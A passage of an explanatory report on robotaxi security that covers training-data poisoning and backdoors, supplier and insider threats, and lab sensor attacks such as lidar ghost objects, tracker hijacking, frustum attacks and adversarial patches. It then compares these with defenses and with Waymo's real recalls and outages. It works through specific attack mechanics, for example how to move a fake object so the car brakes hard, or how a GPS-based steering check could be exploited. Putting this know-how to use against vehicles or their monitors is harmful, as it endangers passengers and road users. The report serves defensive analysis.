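- Remote staff can influence the data too. Motional's reply to Markey explains that path plans reviewed by its staff can become "high-confidence training data" for the fleet.

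An attacker could also stage odd scenes in front of passing robotaxis and hope that the operator uses the recordings as training data. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so a few staged scenes would be a tiny share of what it records. But developers search their recordings for rare situations, which makes a strange scene more likely to be selected for training. The attacker would still need the scene to be labelled incorrectly, which is difficult without inside help.

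To defend against backdoors, developers can record where each training example came from, have two people label it independently, and look for small marks that strongly change the model's answer. Lidar and a stored map would also limit the effect of a misread stop sign. Nobody has publicly documented a planted backdoor in a deployed robotaxi, but one that nobody has triggered would be very hard to notice, especially in an end-to-end model.

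### Parts from abroad

A robotaxi contains computers, radios and sensors from many suppliers, and some suppliers can update their products after delivery. American officials fear that a foreign government, particularly China's, could order a supplier to misuse that access. Waymo told Markey that it strongly supports the US rule restricting foreign technology in connected vehicles.

In 2025, the Oslo public transport agency Ruter examined an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the bus remotely for software updates and diagnostics, and concluded that the company could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had ever done so. Many carmakers have similar access to the vehicles they sell, so the access alone is little evidence of Yutong's intentions. But a transport agency that buys hundreds of buses from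 one manufacturer depends on that manufacturer and its government not to disable them.

Waymo's newest robotaxi is based on a van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Waymo says it receives the vans without the manufacturer's wireless systems and installs its own driving computers and sensors in the United States. This removes the most obvious route for a remote command. It protects less against a hidden function that acts on a certain date without an outside signal, though a supplier would risk its whole business by building one into a product that customers can take apart.

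### Employees with too much access

Misuse by insiders is better documented than sabotage by suppliers. In 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or wouldn't stop honking. They had bought the cars from a dealership that installed a device for disabling the vehicles of customers who missed payments. According to the police, an employee whom the dealership had laid off used a colleague's account to go through the customer list and trigger the devices. The device couldn't stop a moving car, which probably prevented injuries.

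Outsiders may also try to recruit an employee. In 2020, a Russian man offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The worker told Tesla, and the man later pleaded guilty. He planned to steal data and demand a ransom, not to interfere with cars, but similar access might be a first step toward the systems that produce the cars' software updates.

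After the Subaru break-in, Curry wrote that the car industry's underlying problem is that "the whole thing relies on trust." In his example, an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because such searches are part of the job.

An operator can reduce that reliance by limiting what each account can do. Tesla's remote staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it, so a dishonest employee can't simply work through a list of vehicles as the man in Austin did. An operator could also cap the number of vehicles one account can command in an hour and require a second person's approval for anything that affects the whole fleet. The engineers who maintain these limits could still remove them, so their changes need a second person's approval too.

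## Do laboratory attacks still work on a complete vehicle, and what stops them?

An intruder with a stolen staff account can send instructions to a robotaxi directly, but when someone fools one of its sensors, the error must still get through the rest of the driving software to affect how the vehicle drives. Many laboratory attacks would probably fail at this stage, although researchers have seldom tested this. Attacks that make a vehicle stop seem more likely to work than attacks that steer it off course. Adding sensors helps protect against sensor attacks, but researchers have built objects that fool several at once.

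### What an error needs to survive

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues trace each attack through the software with a diagram they call a System Error Propagation Graph. The graph starts with the attacker's action, such as firing a laser at the lidar. Arrows lead from there through the resulting errors, such as a falsely detected object, to a physical consequence such as hard braking. An arrow can carry a condition for the error to spread further. For example, a false object in the lidar data gets through sensor fusion only if the fusion gives the lidar more weight than the camera.

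Whether an error meets these conditions depends mainly on three properties:

- Precision is how closely the attacker can control the error. Bad weather, poor aim and ignorance of the vehicle's software all reduce it.
- Continuity is how reliably the error persists from one frame to the next. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't get the top grade.
- Distance is how far the false or missing object is from the vehicle. Only a nearby error leads to hard braking or a collision.

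Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved the differences between their versions. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six points, at least 90% rated the graph they reviewed correct or largely correct. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty, which is a weakness. A graph can show that an attack has a possible route to a crash, but not how often the attack would succeed.

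### Two ways for a ghost car to cause braking

The survey's worked example is a lidar attack that injects a false vehicle to make a car brake hard for nothing. The obvious method is to put the ghost directly in front of the car. It has to be close, because a car can stop gently for a distant obstacle:

deceleration needed = speed² / (2 × distance).

The closer a fake object appears, the harder a car has to brake to avoid it. A car moving at 10 meters per second must decelerate at 1.25 meters per second squared to stop within 40 meters, but at 5 meters per second squared to stop within 10 meters. Close objects are also the hardest to fake, because a real car nearby reflects many laser pulses, so the attacker has to place many false points accurately. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to fake an object less than 5 meters away if the car has a recent lidar and robust detection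 software.

The other method exploits the prediction software. The attacker creates a ghost at medium range and moves it a little between scans, so that the tracking software calculates a speed for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ghost appears 15 meters ahead and 9 meters to the left of a car moving at 10 meters per second. A stationary ghost there would be out of the car's way, but one moving right at 6 meters per second would reach the same spot as the car in 1.5 seconds. To stop 3 meters short of that spot, the car has to brake immediately at more than 4 meters per second squared, although the ghost is still about 17 meters away.

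At ten scans per second, the attacker has to move the ghost 60 centimeters between scans until the tracking software confirms its track. The software keeps a track through an occasional missed detection, so the ghost survives if the attack fails for one scan. This also makes it harder to hide a real pedestrian, because the software continues to track someone it detected a moment ago.

Zhang and colleagues consider the moving ghost feasible with existing techniques but haven't demonstrated it on a vehicle. For either ghost to work, the vehicle would also have to react to it even though the camera showed an empty road.

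### Attacks on tracking and prediction

In an attack called tracker hijacking, an adversarial pattern slightly shifts the detected position of a real object for a few frames. The tracker treats the shift as movement and calculates a false speed. When the detections return to normal, the predicted position may be so far off that the tracker fails to match the object with its correct position. Most of these attacks are designed for vehicles that detect objects with cameras alone.

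Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder version on a recorded drive by changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handles each type of object separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the one for the car. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the vehicle had no forecast for the nearby car. This attack only requires the software to misclassify the car, not to miss it entirely. But the researchers inserted the wrong labels themselves, so the test doesn't show that a pattern on a real car would have the same effect.

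In another test on recorded data, the researchers shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a meter. This made all the surrounding cars appear slightly out of place, and the prediction software wrongly forecast that one of them would accelerate toward the vehicle. A false satellite signal might therefore cause sudden braking as well as a gradual drift out of the lane.

People can also mislead a vehicle's prediction software by the way they drive. In several studies, researchers computed a path for a real car that would make the victim's software wrongly forecast where that car would go. Such a path is hard to drive accurately, and misleading the software for six frames in a row proved much harder than misleading it once. In 2024, another team placed objects around a parked car, which disturbed the lidar software's estimate of the car's position. The prediction software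 then predicted that the parked car would move, so the self-driving vehicle braked hard to let it go first.

The parked-car attack would probably not work on Baidu's Apollo software, because Apollo makes no forecast for stationary objects. It also smooths each object's track before making a forecast. It does use the neural network that researchers have attacked, but only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. On other roads, it mainly predicts that cars will follow their lanes.

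These features exist largely to handle noise in ordinary detections, but they also stop some attacks. Researchers who connect a detector, a tracker and a prediction model themselves may leave such features out and overestimate the danger. But the features differ between driving systems, so an attack that fails on Apollo could still work on another system.

### When the sensors disagree

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 might still work against fusion, but nobody has shown that they do.

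Fusion helps because one sensor can detect what another misses. If a camera and a lidar fail for unrelated reasons and each misses a pedestrian 1% of the time, both miss the pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. An attacker who can fool only the lidar still needs the camera to fail.

How much a second sensor helps depends on what the software does when the two disagree. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor detects an object, an attacker must hide a pedestrian from both to cause a collision, but can stop the vehicle by making just one detect an object that isn't there. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect an object, the attacker must fool both to stop it, but only one to hide a pedestrian.

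Real systems combine sensor data in more complicated ways, and a third sensor such as radar lets them take a majority vote. But as long as designers prefer unnecessary braking to hitting a pedestrian, attackers who only want to stop the vehicle have an advantage.

### Fooling several sensors at once

Two sensors give much less protection if the same object can fool both. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed traffic cone that did this in 2021. It looked like a damaged cone to people, but its shape made both the camera and lidar software miss it, which caused collisions. Later researchers made objects that interfere with cameras, lidar and radar together.

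An attacker can also make false data from a single sensor determine the combined result. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a car's outline in the image could match objects at many distances within a widening wedge of space. In a "frustum attack," the attacker injects false lidar points inside the wedge that contains a real car, but at a different distance. Both sensors then detect a car in that direction, and the software takes the wrong distance from the lidar. Checking the car's apparent size would be less useful against small distance errors but could catch large ones, since a car looks more than two and a half times as wide at 15 meters as at 40.

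*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) argues that researchers should treat sensor fusion as a target as well as a defense. Only seven of the 48 studies it reviews attacked fused systems. Sixteen proposed a defense based on several sensors, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

That criticism is fair, but their own experiment adds little support. They imagine an attacker who projects an infrared pattern that the camera software misclassifies as a pedestrian and injects a matching cluster of false lidar points. The two signals would have to coincide within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. At a relative speed of 20 meters per second, a 50-millisecond mismatch corresponds to 1 meter of travel.

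The researchers simulated only the result of such an attack, by pasting a picture of a real pedestrian into a recorded street scene and adding matching lidar points. The detection software reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

Khan and colleagues call this software a fusion model, but it was PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in their paper as a lidar detector. The false points alone may have produced the pedestrian, in which case the picture made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation also left out the camera's infrared filter, the weakening of the beam over distance and the precise timing that a lidar attack requires.

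### What a simulator can show

Most tests of attacks on complete driving systems take place in simulators, which are cheaper than real vehicles and can't hurt anyone. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, distinguishes closed-loop tests, in which the car's decisions affect what it sees next, from open-loop tests, which use recorded drives. If the software decides to swerve during a recorded drive, the next image still shows the road from the original path, so an open-loop test can't show whether the car would have recovered.

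Attacks that do well against a single model can fail against a complete driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could leave the complete system's behavior unchanged. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues explain that the attacks' designers had largely ignored the vehicle's physical properties, such as how fast it can brake and where its sensors sit. When Wang's team took these into account, the success rate rose by about 70%. An attack that fails on a complete system may therefore only need better engineering.

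Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined why some attacks fail. In CARLA, a simulator of city driving, they tested three camera-based driving programs from a public competition. Knowing the internal numbers of each program's neural network, they computed patterns to place in the street. Some patterns were meant to make the car stop, and others to steer it into the opposing lane or make it miss a turn.

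| Program | Stopping pattern | Steering pattern | Steering pattern, direction check switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Car kept to its route | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Car kept to its route | Car kept to its route |
| Rails | Car stopped | No result reported | No result reported |

The steering patterns did fool the neural networks. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a path to the left, but the car continued straight. TCP and NEAT both compare the planned path with the direction of the next point on the route, which they get from satellite positioning. If the two differ too much, the program steers toward that point instead of following the network's path. Even when the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lanes.

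NEAT resisted the pattern even without this check, probably because its controller, which turns a planned path into steering commands, did not pass on the fairly small error.

A simulator suits this kind of question because researchers can switch off one part of the software and repeat the same drive. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a printed pattern would work outdoors. In the TCP test, a stopping pattern failed if the researchers hadn't adjusted it for the simulator's lighting. They eventually turned off realistic lighting on the patterns. They also tested only two locations in one simulated town.

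Laser attacks are even harder to simulate. According to Khan and colleagues, common simulators have no built-in way to reproduce these attacks realistically, including details such as how infrared light overloads a camera or how a lidar times its pulses. Only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed included real-world tests.

### Whose software researchers have attacked

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers in which researchers attacked a neural network and reported how the whole vehicle or drone behaved. Thirteen of the attacks targeted perception, seven targeted end-to-end models and one targeted prediction and planning. Only one paper reported collisions with pedestrians. The search ended in January 2024, so it misses later work, and the review excludes attacks that don't involve a neural network.

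The papers are fairly evenly divided between systems with one type of sensor and systems that combine several, so combining sensors (fusion) doesn't make a vehicle immune. But nearly every attack on a fused system required full knowledge of the neural network, though rarely much knowledge of the rest of the software. An operator that keeps its network secret therefore gains some protection, unless the network leaks or an attacker can build a close enough copy to practice on.

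Most of this evidence comes from software that anyone can download, such as Apollo and the competition programs in CARLA. Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses the programs they attacked. Robotaxi operators' private software probably has many more safeguards, but outsiders can't check how well these work.

The evidence on end-to-end models is especially thin. Zhang and colleagues leave them out, while Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include them and suspect that these models are highly vulnerable because they act directly on sensor data. But most of the seven attacks the latter team found only made a model predict the wrong steering angle, and one of those was the dirty-road attack on driver assistance. A commercial end-to-end system may use several sensors and have a separate collision check. TCP's direction check shows how much an added check can matter, but there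 isn't enough evidence to say whether a robotaxi with an end-to-end model is easier to fool than one with a modular system.

### Checking whether the scene makes sense

A vehicle can look for measurements that are physically impossible or that contradict one another. A real car blocks laser pulses, so if the lidar detects objects through a car, that car may be fake. A "pedestrian" that moves like a car is also suspicious.

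Some checks, such as the comparison of lidar and inertial data by Nagata's team, have done well in simulations, but attackers can adapt. Older lidar attacks left many gaps in a ghost car, and newer equipment should leave far fewer. A ghost that moves smoothly toward the vehicle's path may also pass a test for plausible motion.

A check must also raise few false alarms in normal traffic. If it examines ten frames per second and wrongly flags one in 10,000, the vehicle gets 3.6 false alarms an hour. The vehicle can't pull over for each one, but it could slow down briefly until the next few frames show whether the alarm was real.

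### Training the software to resist

Developers can include attacks in a model's training, which is called adversarial training. The training then minimizes roughly

average over all examples of (largest error that a permitted change can cause).

The developers decide which changes are "permitted." If they allow only small changes in pixel colors, the model may learn to resist those and still fail when someone puts up a large poster. Some researchers prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, including for models that combine camera and lidar data. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

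Another defense is to clean the data before the model uses it, for example by smoothing it. This can remove useful information along with the attack. In Ma's tests, the strictest patch filter hid most real signs from the detector. In *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, Kim and Kaur (2024) conclude that existing lidar defenses often fall short, although they consider lidar data harder to attack than camera images.

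### A final check on the steering and brakes

A runtime monitor checks what the vehicle is about to do and overrules commands that look unsafe. The direction check in TCP and NEAT is a simple example, and it has the clearest measured benefit of the defenses that apply to many kinds of attack. Wong and colleagues found that this kind of rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. A monitor can catch a bad command regardless of its cause, including a software fault.

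Monitors are better at catching large errors than subtle ones. A slow drift toward the edge of the lane may stay within the limits until it is too late. TCP's check also didn't help against the patterns that stopped the car, because a stationary car isn't heading in the wrong direction. The check relies on the satellite position, which the attacker in this experiment couldn't change. An attacker who could also spoof that position might use the check to steer the car off course.

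A collision monitor has a similar problem if it uses the same list of objects as the planner. If an attack has removed a pedestrian from that list, the monitor will approve a path through them. The monitor needs its own sensor data, or at least separate software to interpret the shared data.

### Asking other vehicles

Vehicles could also compare their detections with those of nearby vehicles. A laser aimed at one car usually won't affect another car across the street, so the second car could report that the fake object isn't there. If three vehicles can see the same spot, the other two can outvote the one under attack.

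This requires a working radio link and, like any shared perception, honest participants. In 2023, researchers showed that a dishonest participant could add or remove objects at chosen places in another vehicle's view by sharing false lidar data. All the mainstream designs for sharing perception data were vulnerable.

Robotaxis from one operator have an advantage because they can verify that a message comes from their own fleet. But they also tend to have the same sensors and software, so if one of them misses the 3D-printed cone, the others probably will too.

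## How do attacks by people compare with technical failures?

Robotaxis that use the same sensors and software can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Two of the largest known stoppages followed a power failure in San Francisco and an apparent network fault in Wuhan, and neither had a known attacker. But an attacker can choose when and where a failure happens, so a rare attack could do more harm than a common fault. There isn't enough data on attacks to say whether they cause more harm overall than technical failures.

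### Failures without an attacker

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with broken parts and software faults. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops working. Hardware fails more or less at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail. For the most critical functions, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. If all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's fleet drove 15 hours a day, they would accumulate about 25 million hours a year. A function that just met the target would fail dangerously about once every four years across the fleet.

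Software doesn't wear out. A programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so ISO 26262 relies on careful design, review and testing to prevent such errors instead of setting a failure rate for them.

A vehicle can also cause harm when every part works as intended, if it meets a situation its design can't handle. For example, low sun might blind a working camera. ISO 21448 covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality." It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazards safe and to discover the unknown ones through simulation and test driving. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

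Finally, a robotaxi can lose an outside service that it relies on, such as the cellular network, the operator's servers or working traffic lights.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and floods

Waymo's failures in construction zones fall mainly under ISO 21448 because no part had broken. In April 2026, its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, so some vehicles may have detected the closure and still entered.

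In June, Waymo recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. New software made the vehicles better at recognizing construction zones, gave these zones more priority and slowed the vehicles whenever they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the update four days later.

The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo counted 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. On November 5, three of its vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

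California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, calling the practice "an imminent hazard to public safety." The order took effect on November 11, but the DMV didn't announce it until November 17, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the vehicles can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

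None of the 11 incidents led to a collision or an injury, but 11 is too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each incident had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance (0.76¹¹) that none of them did.

The separate November recall over hand signals did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer at an intersection, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The Chinese news outlet 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) describes the fault as failing to stay stopped after first stopping correctly. Police had noticed similar behavior, and a deputy chief in San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research group, that Waymos have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic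 control."

In the May 2026 flood recall, a vehicle on a faster road could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so the sensors weren't necessarily at fault there either. Waymo's temporary remedy was to avoid such conditions, and on November 18 it paused its entire Bay Area service during heavy rain. By then, one Waymo was blocking a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, it paused the service again, this time before the storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

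### When the power or the network fails

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effects in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can proceed. This process worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive too fast for staff to answer promptly, and some vehicles waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides about an hour later.

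Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and fewer than 64 ended with someone retrieving it. The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes stops in ordinary congestion. But a vehicle that drove on after several minutes may still have delayed an ambulance.

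Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, Apollo Go, had a more abrupt failure on March 31, 2026. About 80 to 100 vehicles stopped on major roads, and several drivers rear-ended them, according to Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of vehicles at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries.

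Ifeng attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers, which made the vehicles stop where they were. Customer service also told one passenger that there was a network fault. But the police finding of system failure was only preliminary, and Baidu had still not published the cause when it restarted part of the service in August, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports. The stoppage also affected other companies, because China stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months, until July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

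### A safe stop that hurt someone

A minimal risk condition, usually a stop, is supposed to make a failure less dangerous. But in Wuhan, stopping in the lane created a hazard for the drivers behind. An earlier accident in San Francisco had a much worse result because the vehicle moved again after stopping.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to the curb, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 meters). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

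Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, but in this case it became dangerous because the software had misjudged the situation. Software could make a similar mistake when someone deliberately interferes with a vehicle. For example, a robotaxi that automatically drives away from trouble could drag a person lying in front of it in protest.

### How often robotaxis crash

According to Potter, Waymo claims that, per mile, its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023, found about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo vehicles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so a rate of 0.6 would mean two or three injury crashes a week.

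The researchers count Waymo's crashes using the reports the company must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they take the crashes in police records, add an allowance for unreported crashes, and divide by the estimated number of miles people drove in the same areas. They count a crash regardless of who caused it, so a drunk driver hitting a parked Waymo adds to Waymo's crash rate even though no technology failed.

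The method has some weaknesses. Waymo's own staff do the analysis, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo can also take its vehicles off the road in a storm, while many people keep driving, so a fair comparison would leave those hours out of the human figures.

Despite these objections, Waymo probably does have a real advantage in injury crashes, though its exact size is uncertain. If a sober driver in a new car had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's claimed 82% reduction would still mean 64% fewer than that driver (1 − 0.18/0.5).

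Conclusions about deaths are harder to draw because deaths are so rare. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than that. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has long warned against drawing early conclusions about deaths.

Waymo's record also can't be taken to represent the whole industry. In federal crash data from early 2026, Tesla's robotaxis appeared to crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with monitors on board. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Without a published method, it is unclear what that number measures.

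### Estimating the harm from attacks

Attacks have no comparable rate per million miles. In principle, one could estimate the harm from each type of attack as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × average harm per success.

The success rate and typical harm of blocking a robotaxi are roughly known. Nearly every attempt succeeds because the vehicle won't drive into a person, and the harm is usually a delay or a cleaning bill. The number of attempts is unknown because operators don't publish it.

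Researchers have measured how often attacks on sensors succeed, but mostly on test equipment rather than on a commercial robotaxi. Nobody knows how many people outside research have tried such attacks, and the number could be close to zero. The average harm is also unknown, because a false object might cause a brief slowdown or a serious crash.

For break-ins to an operator's central systems, all three terms are unknown, and their values can easily change the result of the comparison. Suppose people block robotaxis 10,000 times a year at an average cost of $100, or $1 million in total, and a takeover of the whole fleet would cause $5 billion in harm. If the chance of a takeover is 1 in 1,000 each year, its expected annual harm is $5 million, five times that of the blockages. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only $50,000. These numbers are invented, but no available evidence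 rules out either chance.

The absence of documented remote takeovers doesn't help much in estimating how likely they are. Waymo has offered public rides without a safety driver for about six years. If takeovers happened at random, once every two years on average, there would be about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in six years. The calculation also assumes that attackers will behave as they have so far, and a larger fleet may attract more of them.

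An attack's success rate can also change, because an attacker can study a failed attempt and try something else, while a wet road doesn't change in response to a car braking successfully. Researchers adapted in this way when they found a way around pulse fingerprinting in newer lidars.

### Why two sensors can fail together

A second sensor helps a great deal if the two fail independently. As an illustration, if a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in 1,000 encounters, then

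chance that both miss = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Independence means that when the camera misses something, the lidar is no more likely than usual to miss it too. The general rule is

chance that both miss = chance that the camera misses × chance that the lidar misses when the camera does.

Weather can make two sensors much more likely to miss the same object. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in thick fog, where each sensor misses an object one time in 20, and that each sensor misses one in 2,000 the rest of the time. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000, but both miss the same object about 25 times in a million encounters, almost always in fog.

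Even rare attacks can greatly increase how often both sensors miss the same object. Suppose an attacker causes a joint miss in one encounter in 100,000, perhaps with a shape like the 3D-printed cone that fooled a camera and a lidar together. Without fog, chance alone would cause one joint miss per million encounters. The attacks would add 10, raising the rate elevenfold. Each sensor's own miss rate would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000, so an engineer who looked at each sensor separately would probably not notice the change.

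More test driving can reveal the effect of fog, because test vehicles will drive through fog about as often as other vehicles do. But it won't show how often both sensors will fail under attack, unless someone happens to attack the test vehicles. Developers have to try such attacks themselves to find out whether one can make both sensors fail together. Those tests would show how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how many people will attempt it.

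### Choosing the moment

A fault that occurs at a random time is often harmless. Suppose a robotaxi has a pedestrian close in front of it for about one second in every 500. If its perception software fails for a second at random, the chance that someone is in danger is roughly 1 in 500. An attacker on the sidewalk can wait until someone is crossing and then cause the same one-second failure, making it hundreds of times as likely to hurt someone.

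The closed-lane incidents may have ended without a collision partly because nobody was in the vehicles' way. Someone who wanted to harm road workers could try to lead a vehicle into a lane where people were working, but they would need a reliable way to do this. In most of the attacks carried out on the street so far, people seem to have wanted to stop or damage the vehicle.

Technical failures can still be dangerous even when each occurrence is unlikely to hurt anyone, because every vehicle with the same software has the fault on every trip. An attacker, by contrast, has to go somewhere and do something. All 4,488 Waymos had the closed-lane weakness, and it had more chances to cause harm the more they drove on freeways.

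### How many vehicles fail at once

A shared fault doesn't necessarily affect every vehicle at once. Waymo's closed-lane incidents were spread over several weeks because the vehicles reached closures at different times. The incidents formed small clusters where several vehicles took the same route, as seven did in the Bay Area on May 18.

Losing an outside service affects many vehicles together. The stoppage in Wuhan involved up to about twice as many vehicles as the prank in which 50 people ordered Waymos to one dead-end street. The San Francisco power failure caused far more stops, although not all at once. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a fleet just by cutting off a service that the vehicles depend on.

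A roadside poster may fool every vehicle in the fleet that passes it, but the operator can reroute its vehicles once it knows about the problem. An intruder in the operator's systems could also deliberately interfere with the staff and software that would normally respond. A power failure could affect them only by accident, though the one in San Francisco did cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities.

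### Finding the cause and fixing it

Technical faults tend to recur under similar conditions, which makes them easier to investigate. Engineers can replay a recorded drive, change the software and check whether the vehicle now behaves correctly. After the May 18 incidents, Waymo took three weeks to decide on a recall and another week to start the update.

An attacker may never repeat the conditions that caused an emergency stop, and investigators have good reason to suspect an ordinary fault first. Suppose that only one in 10,000 unexplained emergency stops results from an attack, and that investigators of one such stop find a pattern in the lidar data that is 100 times as common in attacks as in faults. The chance that the stop was an attack is still only about 1%. Investigators might therefore reasonably look for a software error and miss a real attack.

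Correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a lasting repair, as Waymo's recalls show.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Setting off too early from stopped school buses | Software update; further violations followed |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for some flooded lanes | Weather limits and map changes as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update; further incidents followed |
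| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No final remedy yet; freeway rides stopped |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for hand signals | Software update, finished before the recall |

Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the school-bus update had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it. The June update also left the vehicles unable to handle some closures. A software update can reach a whole fleet in days, but it may fix only the versions of the problem that the developers had seen.

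A fix for an attack has to work against someone who is looking for a way around it. Unlike a flood, though, an attacker can be arrested, and one who wants money or attention may give up if the attack stops bringing it.

Taking vehicles off the road works against both attacks and technical failures, at least temporarily. Waymo has done this in response to closed lanes, floods and riots. A company can do it quickly, without first diagnosing the problem, but it can't be a long-term answer to a threat that might appear on any street.

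### The same weakness by accident or on purpose

Many weaknesses can cause a technical failure or let people interfere with the vehicle. Waymo's vehicles misread real lane closures, for example, and the man in Denver used cones to create a false one.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what would happen if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. As with handheld signs, the vehicle has no practical way to check. The recall concerned a vehicle that lost sight of an officer, which someone could cause on purpose by standing or parking in the way. Whether the cause is accidental or deliberate, it would help if the vehicle remembered the last instruction and stayed stopped until it had a good reason to move.

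Waymo's response to the power failure should also help if an intruder turns off traffic lights. The company now gets an alert when its vehicles' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as having a blackout so that vehicles there ask for help less often. But an intruder who could falsely mark a region might make vehicles less likely to ask for help when they need it, so this function needs protection too.

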